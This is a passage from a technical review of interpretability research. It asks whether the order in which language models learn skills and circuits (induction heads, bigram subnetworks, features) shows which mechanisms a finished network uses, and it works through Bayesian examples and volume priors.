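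*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences in timing in the same models. In one test, the model saw the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and had to predict another 9. Runs of the same size learned to do this at very different steps, and some of the smaller models never did. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters succeeded, and larger models were faster on average. Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt to date each ability, which makes differences between runs easier to see than averaging over many questions would.

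Average accuracy on a skill can still rise at about the same time in every training run. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ten 410-million-parameter models chose "is" after "the key to the cabinet" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". A pair counted as correct only if the model got both versions right. At step 512, every model scored below 2%. By step 2,000, the median was 96.9% and the worst model scored 88.5%, although the attention heads responsible often changed later. This rise in accuracy happened within about the first 4 billion tokens, too early for Liu and colleagues' checkpoints to show any of it.

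### The same training, but opposite rules

Networks from different training runs can also learn different rules for the same skill. Researchers often study this with networks that turn statements into questions. A network could turn "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb. For "The dog that has barked can swim", moving the main clause's auxiliary correctly gives "Can the dog that has barked swim?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Has the dog that barked can swim?"

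If the training set contains only sentences like the short one, both rules fit it perfectly. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), networks of one type that differed only in random seed ranged from 17% to 90% accuracy on the first word of the question, when tested on sentences where the rules give different answers. The split was sharper in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). With some mixtures of training data, accuracy across 80 seeds clustered near 0% or near 100%, so most networks had settled on one rule or the other. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), networks became stable on the harder sentences only once they had settled on a general rule. Competition between the rules made training unstable and the outcome dependent on the seed.

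This limits what we can infer about a mechanism from the order in which skills appear. A network with either rule scores 100% on ordinary test questions, so knowing when it learned "to form questions" would not show which rule it had learned. We couldn't work that out from other runs either, because some learn one rule and some learn the other.

### How far down does the regularity go?

Some components do appear at about the same time across training runs. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that, for each of six combinations of batch size and text length, induction heads emerged at about the same time across three random seeds. This seems to conflict with the scattered times that Baherwani and colleagues found for repeating digits, a task that also relies on copying from earlier text. But three seeds is a small sample, and induction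 heads as a group may form at a consistent time even if success on a particular prompt depends on chance.

Even when training runs follow a similar schedule, the same part can form in different places in the network. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia models, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to an earlier word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous one. The learning curves were very similar across seeds, but the head that attended most strongly was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

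The order in which parts appear can also depend on how researchers detect them. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), different types of attention head developed their characteristic patterns in the same order in three architectures. Previous-token heads were among the first, and heads that attend to the first token of the text came last. But early in the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, deleting the first-token heads already lowered accuracy considerably, although their attention pattern had only a fiftieth of the strength needed to count as present. In a Pythia model at step 512, the previous-token heads had the right pattern but did not yet perform their function. So even when attention patterns appear in the same order across models, the heads may not start working in the same order.

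A network can learn parts that do equivalent jobs in a nearly random order. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to compute 16 outputs, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The networks learned the outputs suddenly, one after another, in an order that varied between random seeds. The outputs were designed to be equally difficult, so the order was mostly due to chance, as it is for equally strong waves in modular addition.

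The evidence for a stable order is best for broad statistics, such as word frequencies being learned before word pairs. The order of skills is fairly reliable when they differ a lot in difficulty, as copying and translation do, but not when they are similarly difficult. The order of individual circuits is stable only where one is much easier to learn than the others, as with the sign representation. Most pairs of rival mechanisms differ at the level of circuits, where the order seen in other runs is least reliable. Researchers who want to know how the parts of a particular network developed will therefore usually need its own checkpoints.

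## Does the finished network still use the parts it learned first?

A network's early checkpoints may show parts that the finished network no longer uses. For example, a network learning XOR might first compute whether at least one input is 1. That step helps explain the final mechanism only if later training keeps it or builds on it.

### A few weights that predict like a bigram model

Language models resemble a bigram model early in training and then become less like one. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, checked whether finished models still contain a bigram subnetwork, a set of weights that predicts like a bigram model when all the other weights are set to zero.

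A billion-parameter model has far too many subsets of weights to try one by one. Chang and Bergen instead froze the weights and trained a mask, which multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1:

mask value = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

Here m is an adjustable number for each weight, and T is a temperature that falls slightly at every step. If T starts at 1, an m of 0.05 gives a mask value of 0.51. After 5,000 steps T is about 0.007, and the same m gives 0.999. The mask therefore ends up either keeping a weight or removing it. Gradient descent adjusts only the values of m, to reduce

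loss = (mismatch with the bigram model's predictions) + λ × (average mask value)

A larger λ favours smaller subnetworks. The mask does not cover the embeddings or the output table that turns the network's final numbers into word scores, so every subnetwork keeps these in full.

To measure the fit, Chang and Bergen correlated the subnetwork's surprisals with those of a bigram model. A surprisal is the negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next word. In Pythia and GPT-2 models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the correlation levelled off once the subnetwork had about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the full model. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights in the layers, or about 1.4 million, were enough for a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The largest share of these weights was in the first layer's MLP.

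Removing the bigram subnetwork from a finished model did so much damage that the model just repeated one common token. Removing equally many random weights from the same parts of the network made almost no difference. Chang and Bergen also trained masks to imitate the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. In Pythia 1B, the resulting subnetwork contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times as many as expected by chance.

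They then trained new masks at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The subnetworks matched the bigram model best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. The network therefore seems to have kept learning bigrams after this stopped showing in its output, so using the peak in the full model's bigram-like behaviour to date the subnetwork would give too early a date.

After step 4,000, reaching the same fit took more weights. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the network may have partly adapted these weights to more complicated predictions, a kind of reuse that biologists call exaptation. If they are right, the finished network builds on what it learned early but no longer keeps it as a separate part.

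### The same search in an untrained network

If a network has enough random weights, training a mask on it may create a mechanism rather than reveal one that is already there. Chang and Bergen tested this by training masks on networks with random weights, both with and without a trained model's embeddings and output table. The table shows the correlation with the bigram model in each case.

| Network | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
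|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Fully random | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings and output table | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings and output table, no layers | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |

The search for a bigram subnetwork did about as well with random layers as with trained ones, as long as the embeddings were trained. So finding one in a finished model is not, by itself, evidence that training put a bigram mechanism in its layers.

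Chang and Bergen reply that the embeddings explain much but not all of the result, because the correlations are much lower without any layers. They also argue that the subnetworks in trained models can't be arbitrary sets of weights, because removing them does so much damage and they overlap so heavily with the subnetworks that imitate the full model.

The control is also weaker evidence than it looks. These masks had no penalty on size (λ = 0), and without one most masks keep about half of the weights. A bigram model is much easier to build from half of a random network than from 0.17% of it. A fairer control would limit both searches to the same small number of weights.

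But the reply shows only that the weights are important, and they may be important for some other reason. A model that repeats a single token has lost far more than its knowledge of word pairs, so these weights may support almost every prediction it makes. Chang and Bergen say they do not claim that the full model makes hidden bigram predictions. The results at different checkpoints also don't show that the same weights persist, because each new mask could select different ones. Applying the mask from step 4,000 to the finished model could test this.

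### Early induction heads that lose their role

Attention heads are easier to follow than sets of weights, because each head has a fixed place in the network. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each have about a billion active parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many alternative MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token.

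The test sequences contained random tokens in the pattern A B ... A. A head counted as an induction head if, at the second A, it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. Xu compared the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end:

overlap = (heads in both sets) / (heads in at least one set)

If a network has four induction heads early in training and four at the end, and two are the same, the overlap is two out of six distinct heads, or 0.33. Xu found an overlap of 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. With thresholds from 30 to 100 instead of 50, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

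The models reached these similar numbers in different ways. OLMo never lost an induction head. Its overlap is a third because its one early head persisted and two more formed later. Pythia and OLMoE lost early heads. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads at first attended to the right position 165 and 156 times as strongly as to others, but by the end these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1.

A head can lose this attention pattern and still help with the task. Xu therefore removed heads and measured how often the model still predicted B. The result depended on what the head had turned into:

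- **Attention sinks.** These heads attend mostly to the first token, whatever the text says. Three of Pythia's early induction heads became sinks. Removing them cost 10.2 percentage points of accuracy when they were induction heads, but made no real difference at the end.
- **Duplicate-token heads.** These attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token. One of OLMoE's two strongest early heads became one, and removing it from the finished model still cost 3.1 points.

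Finding an earlier occurrence is one step of the induction task, so the OLMoE head had changed roles within what may be the same mechanism. Another OLMoE head was a duplicate-token head throughout and never passed the induction test, but removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points. OLMoE's mechanism therefore changed less than the overlap of 0.29 suggests.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* also reports that a head's attention pattern can appear before or after its function. Because the pattern sometimes appears first, it isn't just a less sensitive sign of the function. Researchers therefore can't infer from the attention pattern alone that the head has joined or left a mechanism.

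Xu's removal results are somewhat uncertain. The finished models predicted B correctly only about 4% to 5% of the time, so a three-point drop is large, but removing random heads can also shift accuracy by several points. Xu compared each drop with four to eight random removals from the same layers. Each model had only one training run, and OLMoE was the only model whose induction heads became duplicate-token heads.

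Whether an early part persists depends partly on what kind of part it is. Unlike some other kinds of head, attention sinks never lost that role once they had formed. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE.

### A role that moves between heads in one layer

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tracks how Pythia 1B predicts the right closing bracket in nested strings such as "( [ ] )" across all 154 of the model's checkpoints. Ji and colleagues measured the margin by which the model scored the correct closing bracket above a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how far this margin fell when they removed each of three heads in layer 7. A negative number means removing the head increased the margin.

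| Head removed | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 2 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Head 4 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Head 5 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

At step 1,000, head 4 was the only one of the three that helped. By the end, only head 2 did. Someone who studied the step-1,000 checkpoint and assumed that its parts would persist would pick the wrong head. Head 4 also switched from helping to hurting and back during training.

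Removing heads one at a time can be misleading when they compensate for one another, as with the eight heads in layer 0. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the margin by 2.80, but the effects of removing each one separately added up to only 0.08. At the end of training, removing them together lowered it by 1.56, and the separate effects added up to 1.33. The model depended on these heads differently by the end, although its margin with all heads intact was almost the same both times, at 3.55 and 3.54.

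The numbers in the table may therefore reflect changes in how well other heads could compensate, as well as changes in what each head did. Part of the measured effect may also come from setting a head's output to zero, which never happens in training. In the finished model, on a separate set of strings, setting the outputs of the eight layer-0 heads to zero lowered the margin by 1.78, but replacing them with their average at each position lowered it by only 0.14. Ji and colleagues studied one model on one artificial task, so we don't know how common such movements are.

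### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* whether a network's algorithm changes when its heads change. They used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In Pythia 160M, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Heads often lost their function like this, but other heads took it over and the model's performance remained stable.

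Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm of the finished model. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, a second group uses this to direct attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. Other heads lower the score of the repeated name. For each step, the researchers calculated

importance of the step = (effect of removing the heads thought to perform it) / (effect of removing everything that could perform it)

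In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the names. The ratios stayed stable from when the circuit formed until the end of training, with no sudden changes when individual heads joined or left the circuit.

This is the best evidence that an algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out. But Tigges and colleagues only measured checkpoints where every type of head in the final algorithm was already present, so their results cannot show whether the network used a different algorithm earlier. High ratios also don't rule out a different algorithm that uses the same heads in the same order. The models differed slightly too. The larger ones used duplicate-token heads for this task, but the 160-million-parameter model did not.

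### Parts that do persist

Some early parts survive even a drastic change. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (*What Survives the Reset*, 2026) trained small models in two stages, and between the stages they replaced the embeddings, the output table and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). When they repeated the second stage three times from the same English-trained model, induction heads formed in nearly the same places each time, with an average overlap of 0.83, and these were the places where the first stage had left its induction heads. When they skipped the first stage and started each run from the same random layers, the overlap was zero.

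They also tested whether these heads were useful. The first stage gave a model an advantage in the second, measured by how well it predicted text. Copying only layer 0, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a random model gave it 79% of this advantage. With six random heads in place of the chosen ones, it got 37% of the advantage. Resetting the chosen parts in the trained model left only 6%.

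Fittschen and colleagues wrote a version of the circuit by hand, without copying any trained weights, and it worked as well as the original trained model. So the head start came from what the circuit does rather than from its particular weights.

Heads may persist over short periods of training and turn over in longer ones, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the turnover in larger models. The second stage in these tests lasted about 140 million tokens or fewer, while the name-copying head in Pythia 160M lost its role after about 30 billion, roughly 200 times as many. Tigges and colleagues also note that in earlier studies with at most 50 million tokens, components seemed to stay the same once they had formed. However, the models and tasks differ in other ways too.

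A part can also persist in one respect and change in another. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, tracked features, which are patterns in a network's activity that respond to particular kinds of text. They extracted these with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break the activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. In each of two Pythia models, about 50 features persisted through most of training. By step 1,000, 73% of these were present in the 160-million-parameter model and 59% in the 410-million-parameter one.

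Removing the persistent features together raised the smaller model's loss by 0.90, while removing similarly broad features that had not persisted raised it by 0.57. The uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap, but the difference was clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14. Nearly all of the effect in the smaller model came from features with no clear meaning, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of text. Removing the 32 features that were easier to interpret together had almost no effect.

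After step 1,000, the persistent features changed little in what they respond to, but the direction in which each one writes to the residual stream kept changing. When Stecher and colleagues gave the features in the finished models their step-1,000 directions, the loss rose about as much as when they removed the features. A researcher could therefore recognise such a feature early and still be wrong about its effect on the finished network. This experiment doesn't show whether the features' roles changed or whether the whole residual stream shifted during training and each feature kept its role within it.

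### Claims about mechanisms that survive a change of parts

A function can persist while the parts that carry it out change, so what researchers can infer from an early checkpoint depends on how specific their claim is. In Pythia 1B, head 4 in layer 7 helped to match brackets at step 1,000 but no longer did so at the end of training. A more general claim, that some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one, stayed true even as the individual heads doing each job changed. This claim describes the types of parts and what each type supplies to the others, but not where they are in the network.

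Even this kind of claim needs checking at later checkpoints, because a network could change its algorithm while its behaviour stays the same. Suppose the XOR network first computes "at least one is 1" in one neuron and later in another. The early stage is still a guide to the final algorithm as long as the output still depends on this intermediate result. To check this, researchers would look for the result in any neuron at each later checkpoint, replace it with its value on a different input, and see whether the output changes as it should under that algorithm. If the test fails at some checkpoint even though the network still computes XOR, the network has probably switched to another algorithm, and its early history is no longer a reason to think it uses the first one.

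## How far should a learning order shift belief between two mechanisms?

If two mechanisms fit the finished network equally well, a learning order should favour one of them only to the extent that the order is more probable under that mechanism. We expect roughly the same order under most rival mechanisms, so seeing it usually shifts belief only a little.

### Bayes' rule for two mechanisms

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. For two mechanisms A and B, it is simplest to write it in terms of odds:

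P(A | order) / P(B | order) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(order | A) / P(order | B)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, or how much more probable A is than B before anyone looks at the order. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed order if the network uses A, divided by its probability if the network uses B. Their product is the posterior odds. If A and B are the only candidates, posterior odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75% for A.

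If researchers have identified the mechanisms of similar networks, they can get the prior odds by counting how often each mechanism occurs, and the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio by counting how often each order occurs with each mechanism. Checkpoints from the network being studied show which order occurred, and therefore which likelihood ratio to use.

Researchers often know only the order in which other networks learned, not the mechanisms they ended up with. That order is evidence about a new network only if the networks tend to share a mechanism. Networks that learn to form questions don't always share one, since some that differ only in their random seed learn opposite rules.

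### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a language model can give the birth year of a book's author when given the title. It might chain two component skills, finding the author and then the author's birth year, or it might go from the title to the year without identifying the author.

Suppose that if the model chains the components, they emerge before the composite skill with probability 0.95. This is less than 1 because a test can miss a component that the model already has in some other form. If the model uses the direct route, suppose the probability is still 0.70, because simpler skills tend to come first.

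| | Components first | Composite skill first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the model chains | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability if it uses the direct route | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.36 | 0.17 |
| Probability of chaining, starting from 50% | 58% | 14% |

If a network learns the components before the composite skill, that is weak evidence for chaining, because the direct route usually produces the same order. The opposite order is much stronger evidence against chaining, because it is six times as probable under the direct route as under chaining.

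This asymmetry arises because one result is much more predictable than the other. A researcher with even odds would expect to see the components first with probability 82.5%. Seeing them first can't raise the probability of chaining by much, because the researcher already largely expected it. The two possible updated probabilities, 58% and 14%, average to the original 50% when weighted by how likely each result is.

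It would take about six independent observations of the expected order to cancel out one of the reverse order, and ten to move even odds past 95%. Independent observations are hard to get, though. Testing the same two skills at more checkpoints mostly repeats the same observation.

The researcher's initial belief also matters. A researcher who starts out 80% confident in chaining ends up 84% confident after seeing the network learn the components first, and 40% confident after seeing the reverse order.

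A researcher can easily count the same regularity twice. Suppose they raise the probability of chaining to 58% because a similar network learned the components first, and then to 65% because this network did too. The second step is valid only if the two observations are independent given the mechanism. If networks almost always learn in the same order, whichever mechanism they use, the researcher could have predicted the second observation from the first, so it should barely change the probability.

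The two probabilities aren't yet available from real studies. Liu and colleagues found that 54 of 76 composite tasks (71%) emerged no earlier than their components, but nobody knows which composite tasks the models chained. Under the illustrative figures, 71% would imply that the models chained only about 4% of the 76 tasks. More likely, the illustrative figures are wrong for these tasks, or some of the recorded orders are wrong.

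### When emergence times are noisy

A recorded order can be wrong because accuracy fluctuates between checkpoints, or because one test is harder than the other. Suppose a fixed share of recorded orders are the reverse of the true ones. With a 10% error rate, the probability of recording the composite skill first is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

if the model chains, and 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.34 if it uses the direct route. The likelihood ratio is now 0.41 instead of 0.17. The table shows the probability of chaining for several error rates, again starting from 50%.

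| Orders recorded wrongly | After components first | After composite skill first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 14% |
| 5% | 57% | 23% |
| 10% | 57% | 29% |
| 20% | 55% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Noise barely affects the weak evidence but quickly weakens the strong evidence. True reversals are rare in models that chain, so even a few measurement errors account for most of the recorded ones. With a 10% error rate, about two thirds of the reversals recorded for chaining models would be mistakes. A researcher who finds a surprising order should check the measurement before drawing conclusions about the mechanism, for example by using more closely spaced checkpoints, other thresholds and a second version of each test.

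Errors that always go in the same direction are worse than random ones because repeating the measurement doesn't average them out. This happens, for example, when the test of a component is harder than the test of the composite skill.

Ties, where both skills emerge between the same two checkpoints, weaken the evidence if they are counted as the expected order. Suppose they make up 30% of cases under either mechanism. A researcher who counts them this way, as Liu and colleagues did, will see the expected order with probability 0.965 under chaining and 0.79 under the direct route. Seeing it raises a 50% belief in chaining to only 55%, instead of the 58% it would reach if ties were excluded. Clear reversals become rarer but remain as informative as before. It is therefore better to report ties separately.

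### An order that every design produces

Transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models all learn word frequencies first, then word pairs, then longer sequences. This is among the most regular learning orders known, but it is poor evidence about how a network works inside, because all three architectures share it. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the decisive cause of this order.

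Suppose that 99% of networks with one internal design show this learning order, and 98% of networks with another do. Seeing the order should raise a 50% belief that a network has the first design to only 50.3%. The same reasoning applies within a single architecture. After learning word frequencies, a network could learn either a table of word pairs or a rule that sorts words into nouns and verbs, so the order gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

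Even an exception to an order this regular may be only weak evidence about the mechanism, because a surprising observation counts strongly against one mechanism only if it is much more likely under the other. In this example, the reverse order has a probability of 1% under one design and 2% under the other. Starting from even odds, observing it would lower the probability of the 1% design to 33%, or only to about 46% with a 5% error rate.

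A regular order can thus be very useful for predicting what the next network will do, even if it gives almost no help in choosing between explanations of it. To choose, researchers need a detail of the order on which the explanations differ. In the word-pair example, they could check whether a network starts predicting verbs after a rare noun as early as after common ones. This is more likely if the network learns a rule based on word classes than if it fills in a table word by word.

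### Chained and direct processing in real language models

The choice in the worked example does arise in language models. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied fully trained models on two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish, or finding a film's director and then the director's birth year. They analysed only questions where the model got each step right separately and also got the whole task right.

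Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output table to the residual stream at every layer, not just the last. This produces a ranking of words at each layer. They scored the intermediate answer as 1 divided by its rank, so an antonym in first place scores 1 and one in twentieth place scores 0.05. They took the highest score at any layer as a sign of how strongly the model represented the intermediate answer.

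In the version of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the scores fell mostly into two groups, with 82% of questions scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Nearly every question about Spanish antonyms had a high score, which suggests the model found the antonym first. Almost every question about directors' birth years had a low score, which suggests the model went directly from the film to the year.

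To check whether the model uses the intermediate answer, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied its internal activity from one question into another. While the model was translating one word's antonym into Spanish, they inserted activity from a run where it was translating a different word's antonym into German. The score of the original answer fell sharply, and the Spanish translation of the other word's antonym became more likely. The intermediate answer therefore affects the output in these tasks. The effects were smaller in tasks about companies and their products.

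The evidence for the direct route is weaker, because the model could represent the director in a form that the logit lens can't detect. There may also be more than two routes. To add 100 to a number and double the result, a model could double the number first and then add 200. Some tasks, including this one, had a fairly even spread of scores, so a model may use more than one mechanism within a task.

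Khandelwal and Pavlick also found a way to predict which route a model takes. In some tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to the embedding of any input brings it close to the correct answer's entry in the output table. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the sign of an intermediate answer, with an r² of 0.65 across tasks. The r² comes from only 12 tasks, three of which involve translating antonyms, and it fell to 0.30 with another method of reading the intermediate answers. Still, for a new task of this kind, how well the addition works may be a better basis for prior odds than the general tendency of simple skills to come first.

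The choice of questions ensured that the model had both component skills whichever route it seemed to take. So a model's ability to find directors and their birth years doesn't show that it combines these skills when it answers a question about a film. If it learned both skills early and the direct association later, its learning order would look just like that of a model that chains the skills. Having both skills also doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. Depending on the task, the model failed on 20% to 100% of the questions for which it could do every step separately.

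Khandelwal and Pavlick did not look at checkpoints, so they did not measure how often the components come first under each route. But they also tested OLMo 2 models, which have public checkpoints. Researchers could sort the tasks by the route the finished model seems to take, then compare the learning orders in the two groups. This would replace the invented 0.95 and 0.70 with measured values, although the route might have changed during training.

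### Priors from the volume of parameter space

We can also set prior odds without training histories, by giving a network random weights many times and recording which function it computes each time. If function f appears once in a thousand tries and function g once in a million, the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of f. If both functions fit all the training data, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same.

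*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that simple functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. It also reports that training finds a given function about as often as random sampling does, counting only the random networks that fit the training data.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this on a larger scale. In one experiment, they trained a network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated each possible list of 100 answers as a separate function, which gives about 10^30 functions that fit the training data. For the comparison with random weights, they used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

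The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the volume of each function is the main influence on which function training finds, and that settings such as the optimiser and batch size have smaller effects.

Volume can favour one function over another by a huge factor, far larger than the 1.36 in the worked example. But this is a prior over functions, so it doesn't help to choose between mechanisms that compute the same function, such as the two XOR algorithms. In principle, researchers could measure the volume of each algorithm instead, but they would need a test to identify which algorithm a given set of weights carries out, and the lack of such a test is the original problem.

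Volume is more useful when the mechanisms give different outputs for some inputs, as the two rules for forming questions do. But since volume and learning order both tend to favour simple solutions, researchers shouldn't multiply them as if they were independent evidence.

Later work has questioned how closely training follows volume. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says it is "likely false for real-world neural networks" that training samples solutions exactly in proportion to their volume. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) tested the idea directly by drawing random weights until a network made no errors on the training set. This method works only with tiny training sets, because a random function gets 32 yes-or-no examples right about once in 4 billion tries. The random networks did worse on new examples than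 trained networks did.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) asked whether this gap depends on the amount of data. They studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, using a random walk through the possible weights that steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. How much it has to steer shows how many networks have each level of accuracy. The table gives the test accuracy of one network on handwritten digits.

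| Training images | Typical random network with no training errors | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The accuracy gap between gradient descent and random sampling shrank from 30 points to 13.5 with more data. It generally shrank in the other networks tested too, though not at every step. Volume may therefore be a better guide to which functions training produces when there is more data. But even equal accuracy would not show that the two methods produce the same functions.

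### When the two priors disagree

Volume and learning order lead to different expectations when many sets of weights implement a mechanism but gradient descent is slow to reach any of them. This may happen in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later answers new ones correctly. Someone who has seen this order in other networks would expect a network that has just reached 99% training accuracy to be memorising, and one trained for much longer to have found the general rule.

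Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, estimated that solutions that generalise take up much more of parameter space than solutions that memorise. If so, a prediction based on volume would pick the general rule from the start and be wrong throughout the long period of memorising. Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their training runs as soon as the network made no training errors. In a grokking task, the network would still be memorising at that point, so the close match they found between training and volume would probably not hold.

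In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why training stays in the smaller region for so long. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute (x² + y) mod 67 and measured how far its weights moved every 20 epochs. This distance fell about a hundredfold in the first 100 epochs, and about another hundredfold by epoch 10,000. When they randomly swapped some weights within each layer, the network generalised much sooner. Adding large random noise to the weights had a similar effect. This suggests that the network kept memorising because its weights were barely moving, which its volume prior doesn't take into account.

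Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about volume. They moved a trained network's weights in 500 random directions and measured how far they could go before the training loss rose above a threshold. In a similar arithmetic task, the region within those distances shrank steadily as the network went from memorising to generalising. By this measure, memorising has the larger volume, which matches what the network learns first but not what it ends up with.

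The two results may be compatible, because Fan and colleagues measured the size of the region around one solution at a time, while Zhang, Shang and colleagues estimated the total for all solutions of a kind. Many small regions can add up to more than a few large ones. The total matters more for setting prior odds, but only if training can move freely between the regions. The experiments with swapped weights suggest that it can't in grokking.

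## Can a learning order rule a mechanism out?

In principle, a learning order can rule out one of two mechanisms rather than just make it less likely. In practice, it usually rules out only a mechanism that the network would have had to learn by a particular route, or one that would have had to be working at a particular checkpoint.

### A missing part, or too little time

The missing-part argument starts from a behaviour that appears too early:

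1. The mechanism cannot produce the behaviour without a certain part.
2. At some checkpoint, the network showed the behaviour.
3. At that checkpoint, the network did not have the part.
4. Therefore the mechanism did not produce the behaviour at that checkpoint.

If the first three statements are true, the fourth must be true as well, but it says nothing about the finished network. That takes two more lines:

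5. After that checkpoint, the network did not change how it produces the behaviour.
6. Therefore the finished network does not use the mechanism.

The time argument is about whether training could have built the part at all:

1. At an early checkpoint, the network had made no progress towards a part that the mechanism needs.
2. By a certain route, training needs at least N steps to build that part.
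3. A later checkpoint came fewer than N steps after the early one.
4. Therefore the network had not built the part by that route at the later checkpoint.

If the network already showed the behaviour at the later checkpoint, it either used another mechanism or built the part in another way.

Both arguments hold only if the prerequisite is truly necessary and the measure would detect it even in a weak or unusual form. Any conclusion about the finished network also requires that the mechanism did not change later. The time argument depends on a minimum learning time as well, which is much harder to establish than a typical one because it must hold for every run that takes the route in question.

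### The steps inside an induction circuit

Induction heads are a good test case because researchers understand their parts unusually well. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies how these parts develop in small transformers with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence contains two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the pictures again. After A 0 B 1 A, for example, the right answer is 0. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the network has to look them up in the current sequence.

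There were five possible labels, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network first plateaued at about 50% accuracy, when it had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence but not which one was right. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

The missing-part argument works here, but only for the early part of training. The induction heads had not yet formed during the plateau, so the induction circuit did not produce the rise from 20% to 50%. Singh and colleagues found that first-layer heads contributed directly to the output early in training but no longer did so at the end. The finished network does use induction heads, so it would be wrong to rule them out by assuming that the network kept its early mechanism.

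Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit into five steps. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, they work like this:

1. A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it.
2. It copies what it finds there, so the position of the label 0 now also carries a copy of A.
3. A second-layer head reads the right information from the residual stream: the final A, the copied A and the label 0.
4. It matches the final A with the copied A, and so attends to the position of 0.
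5. It copies 0 to the output.

The first two steps make up the previous-token head, and the other three make up the induction head. To find out which steps delay one another during training, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They made the results of some steps perfect from the start of training and let gradient descent learn the rest.

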